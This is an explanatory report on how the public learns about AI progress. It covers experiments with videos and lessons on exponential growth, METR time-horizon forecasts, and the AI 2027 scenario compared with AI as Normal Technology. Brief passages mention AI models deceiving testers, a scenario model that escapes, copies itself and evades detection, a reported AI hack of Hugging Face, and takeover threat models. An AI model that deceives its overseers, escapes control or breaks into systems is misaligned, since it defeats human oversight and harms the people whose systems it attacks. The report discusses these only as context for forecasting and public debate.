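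These effects look stronger than those of the political speeches or of just giving people a date for mass job losses, perhaps because the managers were asked about decisions they make themselves. But they answered on five-point scales minutes after watching, and some may later have bought the software anyway.

The displacement video also presented only one side of evidence that Merritt and colleagues call mixed, and no group saw both sides. A manager who had watched it was more cautious, but she wasn't necessarily better informed, and her firm wasn't necessarily better prepared. Postponing AI might give her staff time to retrain, but if she also stopped hiring, young applicants would lose opportunities because of a technology her team wasn't using.

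### Video and text

These videos summarised research, so the managers were still only being told about AI. The experiment can't show whether video works better than text, because every group watched a video, including the neutral one. Comparing it with the experiments that used written speeches doesn't answer the question either, because those had different audiences, messages and questions.

A fair comparison would give one group a recording and another a written account of the same events, with the same facts in the same order. A third group could read the account and get a link to the recording, because people may believe a text more readily when they know they can check it. If all three groups learned equally well, a school could save the cost of making videos that will soon be out of date.

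In a pilot, Merritt and colleagues used a short history of AI as the neutral control video. They replaced it with facts about AI companies because they worried that the history might change managers' beliefs about productivity.

Another trial may soon add evidence on whether videos lead people to act. In June, Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a plan to survey 1,500 people. Each participant watches one of three videos. One explains how technology can replace workers, another how it can make them more productive, and the control video covers an unrelated idea from economics. Separately, half the participants get questions that begin by reminding them of advances in AI. Half also read, near the end of the survey, that AI may enrich people who own businesses and shares. This 3 × 2 × 2 design has twelve combinations, and the researchers can estimate the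 effect of each part by averaging over the others.

Participants can also opt in to "upskilling", meaning training to improve their work skills. Opting in is closer to actual behaviour than a stated plan to retrain. With about 500 people per video, the trial could reliably detect a rise in opt-ins from 10% to roughly 16%, but would often miss a rise to 12%.

Bottan and Preuss planned to collect their data between 16 and 27 June. On 25 October the public registry still listed the trial as in development and had no results.

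### What one performance leaves out

Even an impressive demonstration shows what one system did on one occasion. To know how reliable it is, viewers need to know how many attempts it took. If a system succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A system that completes a task only 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. A company that records five attempts and shows only the best one can make the system look dependable. Similarly, a critic who tries a system that succeeds 90% of the time has a 65% chance of seeing at least one failure in ten attempts, and can post only that failure online.

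Live demonstrations are less misleading, but a few successes are still weak evidence of reliability. Even ten successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about one in four. That rate would be tolerable for first drafts of emails but disastrous for doses of medicine. A teacher could let the class choose the tasks, run each one several times and count the failures. This would at least show students that a system can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on another.

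A single demonstration also doesn't show how fast AI is changing. The people who tried ChatGPT in July 2023 for a study by Haslberger and colleagues learned something about AI as it was then. Someone who still relies on that experience may trust an outdated picture of AI more because it came from firsthand use.

A teacher could help people understand AI progress by playing dated recordings of a 2023 model, a 2025 model and a current one each trying to fix the same faulty program. She would need at least three recordings, because two could show improvement but not whether it was speeding up or slowing down. The task would also have to be hard enough that the newest model sometimes fails, since a task that every model can complete makes AI look as if it has stopped improving. She would also have to explain that she had picked a task on which AI had improved.

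Systems that don't exist yet can't be demonstrated. A filmmaker can stage what a superhuman researcher might do, but this would be a dramatized forecast, and the audience would still need reasons to believe it.

### Accepting the demonstration and rejecting the forecast

Sceptics can accept every demonstration and still reject the forecast, and they may be reasoning correctly. Evidence should change a belief only if it is more likely when the belief is true than when it is false. In terms of odds, the rule is

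new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing this if the forecast is right ÷ chance of seeing it if the forecast is wrong)

Suppose a lawyer thinks there is a one-in-five chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AI will replace most junior lawyers by 2030. She then watches a model draft a good contract. If she had thought such a draft equally likely whether or not the forecast was right, she should still say one in five. If she had thought it twice as likely if the forecast was right, her odds become 1 to 2, or a chance of one in three. Two lawyers who agree that the draft is excellent can therefore still reach different conclusions about the forecast.

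The first lawyer may be doubtful because she thinks clients will insist on a human signature, insurers will refuse to cover AI's mistakes, or cheaper contracts will create more legal work. Seeing a hundred more good drafts wouldn't resolve these doubts, but evidence on what law firms did after buying the software might.

Forecasts of catastrophe rest on several claims, including that AI will become far more capable than people, that it will act against their wishes, and that companies and governments will fail to stop it. A researcher can show a model deceiving its testers, which bears on the second claim. But someone who believes that governments would shut down a dangerous system in time can accept that result and remain unworried, and nobody can safely demonstrate that governments would fail.

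How the researcher set up the demonstration also matters. If she told the model to pursue a goal no matter what and it did, a sceptic can fairly reply that it followed instructions. The real break-in that Engagious described to its focus groups is harder to dismiss that way, which may partly explain why conservatives found it persuasive.

Sceptics can also abuse this argument. After almost any demonstration, people can easily say they expected the result all along, and they often sincerely believe it. A teacher can guard against this by asking everyone to write down beforehand whether the system will succeed and what result would change their mind about the forecast. A student who predicted failure and then sees the system succeed has found a mistake in her understanding of AI. If she predicted success and still rejects the forecast, the class can discuss her doubts about employers or governments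 instead of the software.

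## Lessons in exponential growth

A class that has compared recordings of a 2023 AI model, a 2025 model and a current one still has to work out where the same rate of progress would lead. People usually guess too low, because of exponential growth bias. Researchers have tested short lessons that reduce this bias. The lessons most similar to one about AI are from 2020 and taught people how quickly the coronavirus was spreading.

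### How people continue a growing series

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people five numbers from a growing series, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to predict a later one. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants gave estimates below half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth.

Each number in that series is about 2.7 times the one before. People saw that the numbers were growing and kept multiplying, but by too little. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978), describe the mistake with a simple model. If the true multiplier is e^b, people use

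α × e^(βb)

where α is about 1 and β is usually below 0.2. For this series b is 1, so someone with a β of 0.2 multiplies by 1.2 at each step. Four steps after 148, the series should reach about 8,100, but this person would say about 330.

Asking people to predict one year at a time did not help, because they used the same small multiplier each time. Showing people more data made their predictions worse. Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students three, five or seven numbers from the same stretch of a series. Students who saw seven numbers gave answers about a third as large as those given by students who saw three. Wagenaar and Timmers think people judge growth by the gaps between neighbouring numbers, which shrink as the numbers get closer together. People might therefore learn less from a chart crowded with AI models than from three well-spaced results.

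Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and complains that researchers cite it more and more. But later experiments with other methods also found the bias, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on that study.

The bias also shows up in how people handle money. Someone who estimates the growth of $1,000 at 7% a year by adding $70 for each of 40 years will expect $3,800. The correct figure is about $15,000, because the interest also earns interest. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that households with more of this bias borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar households. *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption* (2016) estimates that about a third of Americans have the bias in full, and reports that a simple lesson using graphs made no difference.

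People also don't realise how wrong they are. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (2019) found that participants strongly overestimated the accuracy of their answers, although they were paid to be accurate. A calculator can correct their arithmetic but not a misunderstanding of what to calculate.

### Teaching people how the coronavirus spread

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies conducted in the second half of March 2020. The participants were Americans recruited through Amazon MTurk, a website that pays people for small online tasks.

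In the first study, participants guessed the total number of US cases on each of the past five days. Their guesses rose in almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average, they underestimated the growth by 46%. They overestimated the early numbers, so they hadn't simply assumed that the virus was rare.

The second study tested a three-sentence lesson. A randomly chosen group read that many people wrongly assume cases grow at a steady pace, when the number was doubling every three days. This group's guesses followed the real curve more closely than the control group's, and its members supported social distancing more (p = 0.019).

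In the third study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated what the total would be 15 days later. The treatment group first wrote down estimates for days 3, 6, 9 and 12. This group's final estimates were 173% higher than the control group's, and its members were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown (p = 0.024).

Lammers and colleagues suggest that their lessons worked, unlike earlier ones, because the virus was in the news and threatened people personally. The third study's result has a simpler explanation. Participants in 1975 had to estimate the multiplier themselves, got it wrong and repeated the mistake at each step, whereas those in 2020 were given the right multiplier and only had to apply it. A teacher should therefore state the doubling time and have students work through the doublings one by one.

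The effect on policy views is harder to judge. The article's text gives p-values for the rise in support, but not the size of the rise or the number of participants. The studies also did not measure whether people stayed at home more or still understood the growth a month later.

*Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* (Jäckle and Ettensperger, 2021) adapted the third study for 124 German political science students in November 2020. Most had recently studied mathematics at school, and politicians had been talking about exponential growth for months, but the students still underestimated it. Those who received help gave estimates 142% higher than the others. Their approval of limits on meeting other people was about 0.8 points higher on a ten-point scale (p = 0.037). Approval of closing restaurants, wearing masks and teaching partly online did not rise significantly.

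That is a partial replication at best. With a standard correction for testing four policies, even the result for contact limits would not be significant. Only the treatment group was told to double the number every three days, so this hint may have helped more than the steps did. Jäckle and Ettensperger also suspect that 10–15% of the original American participants answered carelessly, which would have raised the average estimates.

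Both experiments treated higher estimates as better. Jäckle and Ettensperger told students that the United States had about 50,000 cases on 25 March 2020 and asked for the number on 9 April. Five doublings would give 1.6 million, but the actual count was under half a million because the spread had slowed. A student who underestimated the growth could therefore have come closer to the actual count than one who calculated the doublings correctly.

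### Asking the question another way

How a teacher words a question can matter as much as the lesson. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) randomly assigned 459 Swiss students to four versions of the same problem about a country with 974 cases and asked them not to use calculators.

| Growth described as | Question | Share who underestimated growth | Median answer | Correct answer |
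|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases in 30 days? | 90% | 15,000 | About 1 million |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases in 30 days? | 67% | 256,000 | About 1 million |
| 26% a day | Time until 1 million cases? | 42% | 30 days | 30 days |
| Doubling every 3 days | Time until 1 million cases? | 21% | 30 days | 30 days |

A month is a natural guess, so some of the students may have got it right by luck. But they also did well with slower growth, when the right answer was 80 days and the median answers were 90 and 80. Asking how long something will take, and giving the doubling time, seems to make the problem much easier.

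Warning people about the bias seems to help less. Schonger and Sele report that students who knew about it still drastically underestimated growth, and that earlier attempts to teach people to overcome it had mixed results.

Graphs can help if they use a logarithmic scale, on which each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) found that people underestimated epidemics most on ordinary graphs and came close to the right answer on logarithmic ones. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) likewise found that people extend straight trends accurately. But a straight line makes it easy to forget that each doubling adds as much as all the earlier ones combined.

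### When AI might reach eight hours

The same method works for METR's 80% time horizon. To find when it would reach a given length, a student needs two lines of arithmetic:

doublings needed = log2(target ÷ current horizon)

months needed = doublings × doubling time

The table shows when the best 80% horizons at the start and near the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey would each reach eight hours if horizons doubled every four or seven months.

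| Starting point | Doublings needed | If it doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours, 20 April | 2.4 | About 10 months (February 2027) | About 17 months (September 2027) |
| 3 hours 6 minutes, 8 May | 1.4 | 5.5 months (October 2026) | 9.6 months (February 2027) |

The record doubled in 18 days because METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart, not because AI became twice as capable in that time. Results arrive in jumps, so a forecast that starts from the newest one can be off by months. Fitting a line through many results is safer.

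Later measurements fit the faster dates better. If the work-week tasks that Faisal reported in November correspond to a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the formula in the opening section gives an 80% horizon of 10 hours when b is 1, or about 7 hours when b is 0.8. The 80% horizon had therefore probably reached or come close to eight hours by November, though this is uncertain because METR has difficulty measuring such long tasks.

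### Whether the forecasters were biased

The institute's panel expected the eight-hour mark to come much later. The panel's own short-term forecasts suggest an explanation other than exponential growth bias.

The public expected the best 80% horizon to grow by 1.5 hours between April and the end of 2026. If they had then made the classic mistake of assuming linear growth, adding the same amount every eight months or so, they would have predicted eight hours by the spring of 2029. Their median was 2037, which implies growth even slower than a straight line. The experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Extending their forecast in a straight line gives eight hours in the autumn of 2028, well before their median of 2030. Only the superforecasters' median of 2028 roughly fits a straight line.

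Linear thinking alone, then, does not explain the 2037 date. Some people may have expected investment to dry up, or thought that long tasks would prove much harder than short ones. Others may have read "eight hours" as a professional's full working day, the mistake METR warns against, and some probably just picked a distant year.

Forecasters who expected a slowdown soon had reasons, but events in 2026 went against them. Even so, a forecaster who understands doubling and expects it to stop needs evidence about AI rather than another lesson about rice on a chessboard. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the AI 2027 scenario feels unrealistic to the public because people lack an intuition for exponential growth. That may be true of some readers, but others may understand the arithmetic and doubt the scenario's assumptions.

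A survey could separate the two groups by giving everyone the current horizon and a doubling time, asking them to calculate when the horizon would reach eight hours, and then asking when they actually expect that to happen and why. Someone who calculates February 2027 but predicts 2032 because she expects a shortage of computer chips has made a forecast that others can check, while someone who can't do the calculation needs the lesson in exponential growth first.

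### Why AI is harder to teach than a virus

Infections can be counted in a unit that stays the same over time, even if testing misses some cases, but AI progress has no such unit. METR infers progress from tests, which it has to replace as they become too easy for newer models. Fithian's estimates also suggest that equal steps on METR's chart don't represent equal progress.

A teacher can also prove that an epidemic must slow down. From 25,000 cases, doubling every three days would infect all of the roughly 330 million people in the US in about six weeks. Schonger and Sele (2021) note in *Intuition and exponential growth* that most exponential processes eventually reach a limit, and that a logistic curve, which levels off, may describe the long run better. AI may have limits too, but nobody knows where they are.

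The trouble is that a logistic curve looks exponential at first. For a quantity that starts at 1 and can never exceed 64, the logistic curve is

y = 64 / (1 + 63 × 2^(−n))

where n is the number of doublings that would have happened without a limit. After two doublings, y is 3.8, while unlimited growth would give 4. After six, y is about 32, and unlimited growth would give 64. Early measurements would have to be accurate to within a few per cent to tell the curves apart, and METR's horizons are far less certain than that, as ErnestScribbler's check showed.

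Growth in AI capabilities also has less direct consequences than growth in infections. When infections double, roughly twice as many people eventually need a hospital bed, as long as the virus and the people catching it stay much the same. When AI's time horizon doubles, the number of jobs it can do does not necessarily double, and employers still have to buy the software, check its work and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

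The coronavirus lessons also pointed to an obvious response, because the virus spreads more slowly when people meet less often. Jäckle and Ettensperger think this is why their students became more supportive only of contact limits, the measure most clearly connected to growth. There is no equally obvious response to AI. Students who learn the arithmetic may agree that AI is improving quickly and still disagree about whether to regulate it, retrain workers or build more of it.

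### Teaching both mistakes

There is a good case for teaching students to extend the AI trend. The trend has continued for years, extending it requires no theory of intelligence, and people who ignored it in 2026 expected too little progress. Extending it is also a useful check on intuition, because people tend to expect next year to be only slightly better than this one.

The case against extrapolating from a doubling time is that the doubling time is uncertain and has already changed. Someone who applied the older seven-month pace in April would have expected eight hours in September 2027, which now looks far too late. Someone who applies today's faster pace could be wrong in the other direction if money, chips or useful training data run short. The error also compounds. Over two years, a four-month doubling time gives a 64-fold increase, while a seven-month one gives about an 11-fold increase.

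A sound lesson would have students calculate with both doubling times and add a third case in which growth levels off. They could then apply the results to a decision. Suppose a school takes 18 months to change its rules on coursework. By the time the new rules start, the time horizon would be about 23 times as long at the faster pace and 6 times as long at the slower one. If growth levels off, the time horizon might hardly change. Even without knowing which will happen, the school can see that it should write rules it can revise.

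Students should also practise on past trends, writing down what could make growth faster or slower before they see what happened. They would learn from the US coronavirus count of March 2020 that a correct calculation can still be a bad forecast, and from AI time horizons between 2019 and 2025 that a trend can speed up.

To test the lesson, a researcher could randomly assign some classes to take it and others to take an ordinary mathematics lesson. A month later, both groups would estimate where several unfamiliar trends went next, including some that continued and some that flattened. The researcher would count both overestimates and underestimates as errors. If students gave larger numbers for everything, their estimates would improve for the trends that continued and get worse for those that flattened.

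## AI 2027 as a dated scenario for the public

A class can use a doubling time to estimate when AI might reach a milestone. A scenario adds what companies, governments and workers might do along the way, told as a story with dates. The best-known one about AI is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published in April 2025. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Kokotajlo had left OpenAI because he thought the company was acting recklessly. Alexander, the blogger who had tested essays about AI risk on his readers, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

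The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI to speed up its own research. It covers 2025 and 2026 several months at a time, then goes month by month through 2027, when AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. One of the two endings, "race", leads to human extinction. The authors wrote the other, "slowdown", afterwards because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

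*AI 2027* names no particular audience. It was meant to start a broad conversation, and its writers promised prizes for the best rival scenarios. They also say they were aiming for accurate prediction, not recommending a course of action. More people read it than they expected, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by the scenario's writers and two of their critics. The blog post *On different worldviews* repeats a report that JD Vance, the US vice president, was among the readers. This is evidence of attention, but it doesn't show what anyone learned.

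### How a scenario can teach

A scenario makes assumptions concrete, so a reader who disagrees can say which one is wrong. *AI 2027* puts a number on the vague claim that AI will speed up AI research. In the scenario, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week of early 2026 as it would in a week and a half without AI. Algorithmic progress means better training methods rather than more computing power, and *AI 2027* estimates that it makes up about half of all AI progress. Speeding it up by 50% would therefore speed up overall progress by about 25%.

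The story also shows how one event leads to another. OpenBrain's model speeds up research, so a Chinese company that stole it could do research almost 50% faster. China's spies think they may get only one chance, so they must choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one that OpenBrain may guard more closely. If AI speeds up research very little, they have much less reason to steal the model, and the rest of the story changes.

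One of the explanatory boxes in AI 2027 shows that faster research also reaches its limits sooner, which a chart of exponential growth can hide. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every year, and AI then makes research 100 times faster. The cost would halve every 3.65 days, but only while there were improvements left to find. If human researchers would have found them all in five to ten years, AI would find them all in 18 to 37 days.

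Readers can also check the story against events. In the scenario, by late 2026 OpenBrain earns $35 billion for the year, the stock market has risen 30%, 10,000 people protest in Washington, and the job market for junior software engineers is "in turmoil". A class could look up the first three, although it would have to choose a real company to stand in for OpenBrain. For the fourth, it would have to define "turmoil" before looking at the evidence.

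Some predictions can come partly true. In the story, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that a model could hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection if it escaped. CBS News reported that a real OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face by September 2026. One student could fairly say that real events were ahead of the story, and another could reply that breaking into a company is much easier than surviving undetected.

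As with demonstrations, readers learn more from such checks if they write down their own predictions first. AI Digest, a group that Lifland co-founded, invited people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared their forecasts with what happened.

### Tabletop exercises

AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In a tabletop exercise, participants take roles such as a president, a general or the head of an AI company, and decide what to do as events unfold. They may discover that two reasonable decisions lead to a crisis, which is hard to learn from a story whose characters have already decided.

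*AI 2027* presents the exercises as research for the scenario and gives no measurements of what the players learned. To test how well an exercise teaches, a researcher could invite officials from forty towns and randomly choose twenty to play first. Six months later, she could check whether those towns had done more than the rest, such as naming someone to handle a cyberattack or changing how they buy software. Asking players whether they enjoyed the game or counting how many left worried wouldn't show whether it had taught them anything. The game's designer also decides how fast its imaginary AI improves, so players could become more confident in a date without hearing any argument for it.

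### How the dates held up

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the measures they could quantify had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July they added a preliminary estimate of about 75%.

The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. A company reached a value of $500 billion in October, four months later than the predicted date of June.

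The overall grade depends on how these results are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo got between 58% and 66% of the predicted pace when they averaged by category. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%, though they consider this a worse guide. They graded progress on METR's 80% time horizon at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, because their original graph contained an error and they used both the faulty curve and a corrected one.

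A forum post from autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, sounds much more favourable, since it says that reality was only about a month behind. The two assessments are closer than they seem. At 65% of the pace, an event due four months after publication takes just over six, so something due in early August 2025 happens in early October. The same pace produces longer delays later on:

actual wait = predicted wait ÷ pace

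In the scenario, AI's rapid climb to superintelligence runs from about January to December 2027, or 21 to 32 months after publication. If progress ran at 65% of that pace, the climb would run from December 2027 to May 2029, and at 75%, from August 2027 to November 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo did a similar calculation for the 65% rate, then chose later dates, between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

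### Forecasts that moved both ways

The authors' forecasts moved later after publication, then earlier. When they published the scenario, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their medians were somewhat later. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that fully automates coding was 2029. The table also gives later medians, but the milestone changes partway down, so not every difference between rows reflects a revised forecast.

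| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo and colleagues explained the April change in enough detail for readers to check it. For example, they shortened their estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by the latest Claude model, and he now thought AI could replace programmers once its 80% horizon reached one year of work rather than three.

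The November change depends mostly on METR's study of Anthropic. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the rise in Anthropic's speed. If the company is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, the speed-up due to AI is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of the scenario. But at the low end of METR's range, an overall speed-up of 1.3, the same calculation gives about 1.24. That is roughly the scenario's level for early 2026, so actual progress would be well behind the scenario.

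The update soon drew criticism. Tadepalli (2026) largely accepted METR's findings when they came out, but now argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that they are evidence about how fast AI is automating AI research, and that superintelligence may also require data from other fields, which takes time to collect. Naam's figures for real work at OpenAI lag behind both the scenario and the test trend. The blog post *Quickly, There's No Time* agrees with Lifland and colleagues that the risk is urgent, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and raises the concern that some people now expect superintelligence that year.

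Frequent revisions to the forecast are useful in teaching if students can see the reason for each one. Students who learn only that AGI is coming in 2027 will be out of date by the next update. If they also learn which evidence changed the forecast, they can judge whether that update is justified.

### Remembering only the title

Most people who hear of *AI 2027* will remember the title and perhaps one alarming detail. They could learn from the title that somebody expects AI to do something important in 2027, but not that the authors thought a later date more likely than not.

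An invented forecast can clear up this confusion. Suppose an expert gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 45% after 2030. The most likely single year is 2027, but the median is 2030, and there is an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive in 2027. In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note about its authors' own forecast to prevent this misunderstanding. Its authors also thought the changes they described for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

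Later titles could add to the confusion. In 2026 the same group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, describes as a proposal to postpone superintelligence until 2040 through international rules. Someone who knew only the group's two titles might think it had moved its forecast back by 13 years. The article's headline includes the phrase "it will start in 2028", but Kokotajlo's prediction of a wave of mass unemployment between 2028 and 2030 and his estimate of a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2029 appear only well into the text.

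Even people who have read the scenario can reduce it to one outcome. *On different worldviews* describes it as predicting human extinction, but that happens in only one of its endings. If 2028 begins without a disaster, a reader who remembers it this way may decide that the whole forecast was foolish, without knowing that progress at 75% of the story's pace would still put the most dramatic changes in 2028.

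### AI as Normal Technology

Later that month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published a rival account, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but didn't escape human control. It describes AI as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, without drastic policies or a technical breakthrough.

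Narayanan and Kapoor's account depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a comparison of the two accounts, identifies diffusion as a central disagreement, because they see far more regulatory, practical and economic obstacles to it than *AI 2027* does. For example, even if an AI system can already read medical scans well, a hospital may still need a regulator's approval, new insurance terms, software that works with its old records and doctors who know when to overrule the system. Making the AI more capable might not make any of these happen sooner.

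Narayanan applied the same reasoning to AI companies in September 2026. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers. They release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are much better off. He expects people to keep doing the parts of a job that are hard to specify as tasks, even when AI can do everything else. METR's November study is evidence against part of this view, since it suggests that AI has already made research at one company much faster, but it offers little evidence about how fast hospitals or insurers will change.

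The word "normal" can mislead people as much as a date can. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had to explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they didn't mean mundane or predictable. A commenter on the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* says "normal technology" brings to mind smartphones and autocorrect. Another commenter reports that Narayanan would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked well without special setup in 2025 or 2026. A teacher could use that as a test, as she would the scenario's dates, but the class would have to agree on what counts as working well.

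If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments have time to adapt existing rules to each use of AI and correct their mistakes. They could set requirements for AI in hospitals, help employers adopt it and make sure people can overrule it. A general halt would then delay useful applications to prevent a danger those rules could manage. If *AI 2027* is closer to the truth, those rules might arrive too late, which is why Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

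The two teams published a joint statement in November 2025. They still disagreed about whether AI would radically transform the world within a decade, but they agreed on more policy than their papers' titles suggest. Kapoor and the other authors accepted that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what its developers intend, so training a model well isn't enough to make it safe. They also thought AI could have effects as large as the internet's and still fail at routine tasks. They wanted governments to track AI development, require openness from developers, arrange independent audits and keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own. They also wanted to prevent AI from improving itself unmonitored. In September 2026 Narayanan called such self-improvement a better target for regulation than a company's use of computing power.

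A voter can support audits without choosing a date, but she needs a view on timing to decide about a pause, because the downsides of a pause are easier to justify if the danger is close.

### A personal warning that spread faster

On 10 February 2026, Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes an AI writing assistant, posted "Something Big Is Happening", an essay of about 5,000 words, on X. It had 65 million views two days later, according to *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole*. The interview *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026) gives 73 million but notes that X's counts aren't always reliable. View counts also don't show how many people read the whole essay.

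Shumer compared the moment with February 2020. In his opening, which the blog post *Matt: Something Big* reprints, schools and offices are open, a few people are talking about a virus, and about three weeks later everyone's life has changed. He then described giving AI a job, leaving it alone and coming back to finished work. Unlike many warnings, his came with practical advice. An encyclopedia entry on the essay, *Something Big Is Happening*, quotes him telling CNBC that workers should "start to use and experiment with AI tools" so that they understand what is coming.

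Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, accepted that AI can complete long, complex tasks at record speed but called the essay's tone and conclusions irresponsible. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objected to the comparison with the pandemic because a virus spreads without anyone's approval, while AI depends on markets, budgets, regulation and liability rules. He also complained that the evidence was almost entirely personal. Kumar, in *Something Big Is Being Sold*, checked the essay claim by claim and found almost nothing false, but many true facts presented without the necessary qualifications.

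The comparison with 2020 is a good illustration of how most people can miss a fast change while it is still small. It is a poor guide to speed, because readers remember how abruptly their offices closed and may expect employers to replace them just as abruptly. Shumer's advice is sensible for someone who has never tried a current model, although his company gains when more people use AI writing tools. But trying AI, like any demonstration, wouldn't show a worker how fast it is improving or how soon her employer will act on it.

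*AI 2027* is far more speculative than Shumer's essay, but its assumptions are easier to find and its numbers are easier to check. His essay is easier to read and ends with a practical step. A teacher could use his opening to get a class interested, then ask students which of his claims they could check a year later.

### Why a detailed story feels more likely than it is

Adding detail to a prediction can only make it less likely. If A is "AI takes over most AI research by 2029" and B is "China steals the leading model", then

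chance of A and B = chance of A × chance of B if A happens

and this can never be higher than the chance of A alone. People often judge the longer story more likely anyway, because the details help them picture how it could happen. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. A story with ten details, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, has only about an 11% chance of being right in every detail.

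In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through specific possibilities is valuable even when a particular one is unlikely. He is right that an unlikely scenario can be useful, but readers need to know that it's unlikely.

Critics can also misuse the argument by rejecting the broad claim of rapid progress because the exact story is unlikely. The story would be wrong if the protest in Washington drew 6,000 people instead of 10,000, but that would barely affect the broad claim. AI could take over most AI research in thousands of ways, each improbable on its own, so readers should judge that claim separately from the story.

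Detail can also bias the date. Suppose a new technology has to pass through five stages, each with a 60% chance of taking four months and a 40% chance of taking twelve. A writer who picks the likelier outcome at every stage will write a story that lasts 20 months. The chance that all five stages take four months is only about 8%, and the typical total is 36 months. Each step in the story is plausible, but the story as a whole is too fast because any stage can run late and none can finish early.

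To see whether readers make these mistakes, a researcher could randomly assign people to read either the full scenario or a half-page outline with the same main claims and reasons. Both groups would then estimate the probability of each claim and of the whole story. If readers of the full scenario gave higher estimates, the added detail would have persuaded them. Anyone who rated the whole story as more likely than one of its parts would have committed the conjunction fallacy.

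### Presenting several scenarios

A class can read *AI 2027* beside *AI as Normal Technology* and a third account in which progress slows because money or chips run short. Students can then see that the same facts allow different futures, and ask what evidence would distinguish them. If AI companies automated nearly every research task, a severalfold increase in their rate of progress would support *AI 2027*. Modest gains would support *AI as Normal Technology* if the limit was that people still had to choose the problems and approve the results.

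*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates the direction of change from its speed and scale, which is a useful way to organise the discussion. Many people could agree that AI will do more of the work of building AI and still disagree about whether this will take two years or twenty. Without that distinction, a student who doubts the date 2027 may think she has to reject the rest of the scenario.

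Students who are given three scenarios may assume that each has a one-in-three chance. The teacher should say that nobody chose them to be equally likely, and allow for outcomes that none of them describes. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) gives a reason to allow for other outcomes, arguing that AI is far harder to predict than a comparison with electricity suggests. Students may also think the sensible answer lies halfway between the accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* is hard to find. The accounts disagree about what causes change, so averaging their dates would produce a forecast that neither side has a reason to believe.

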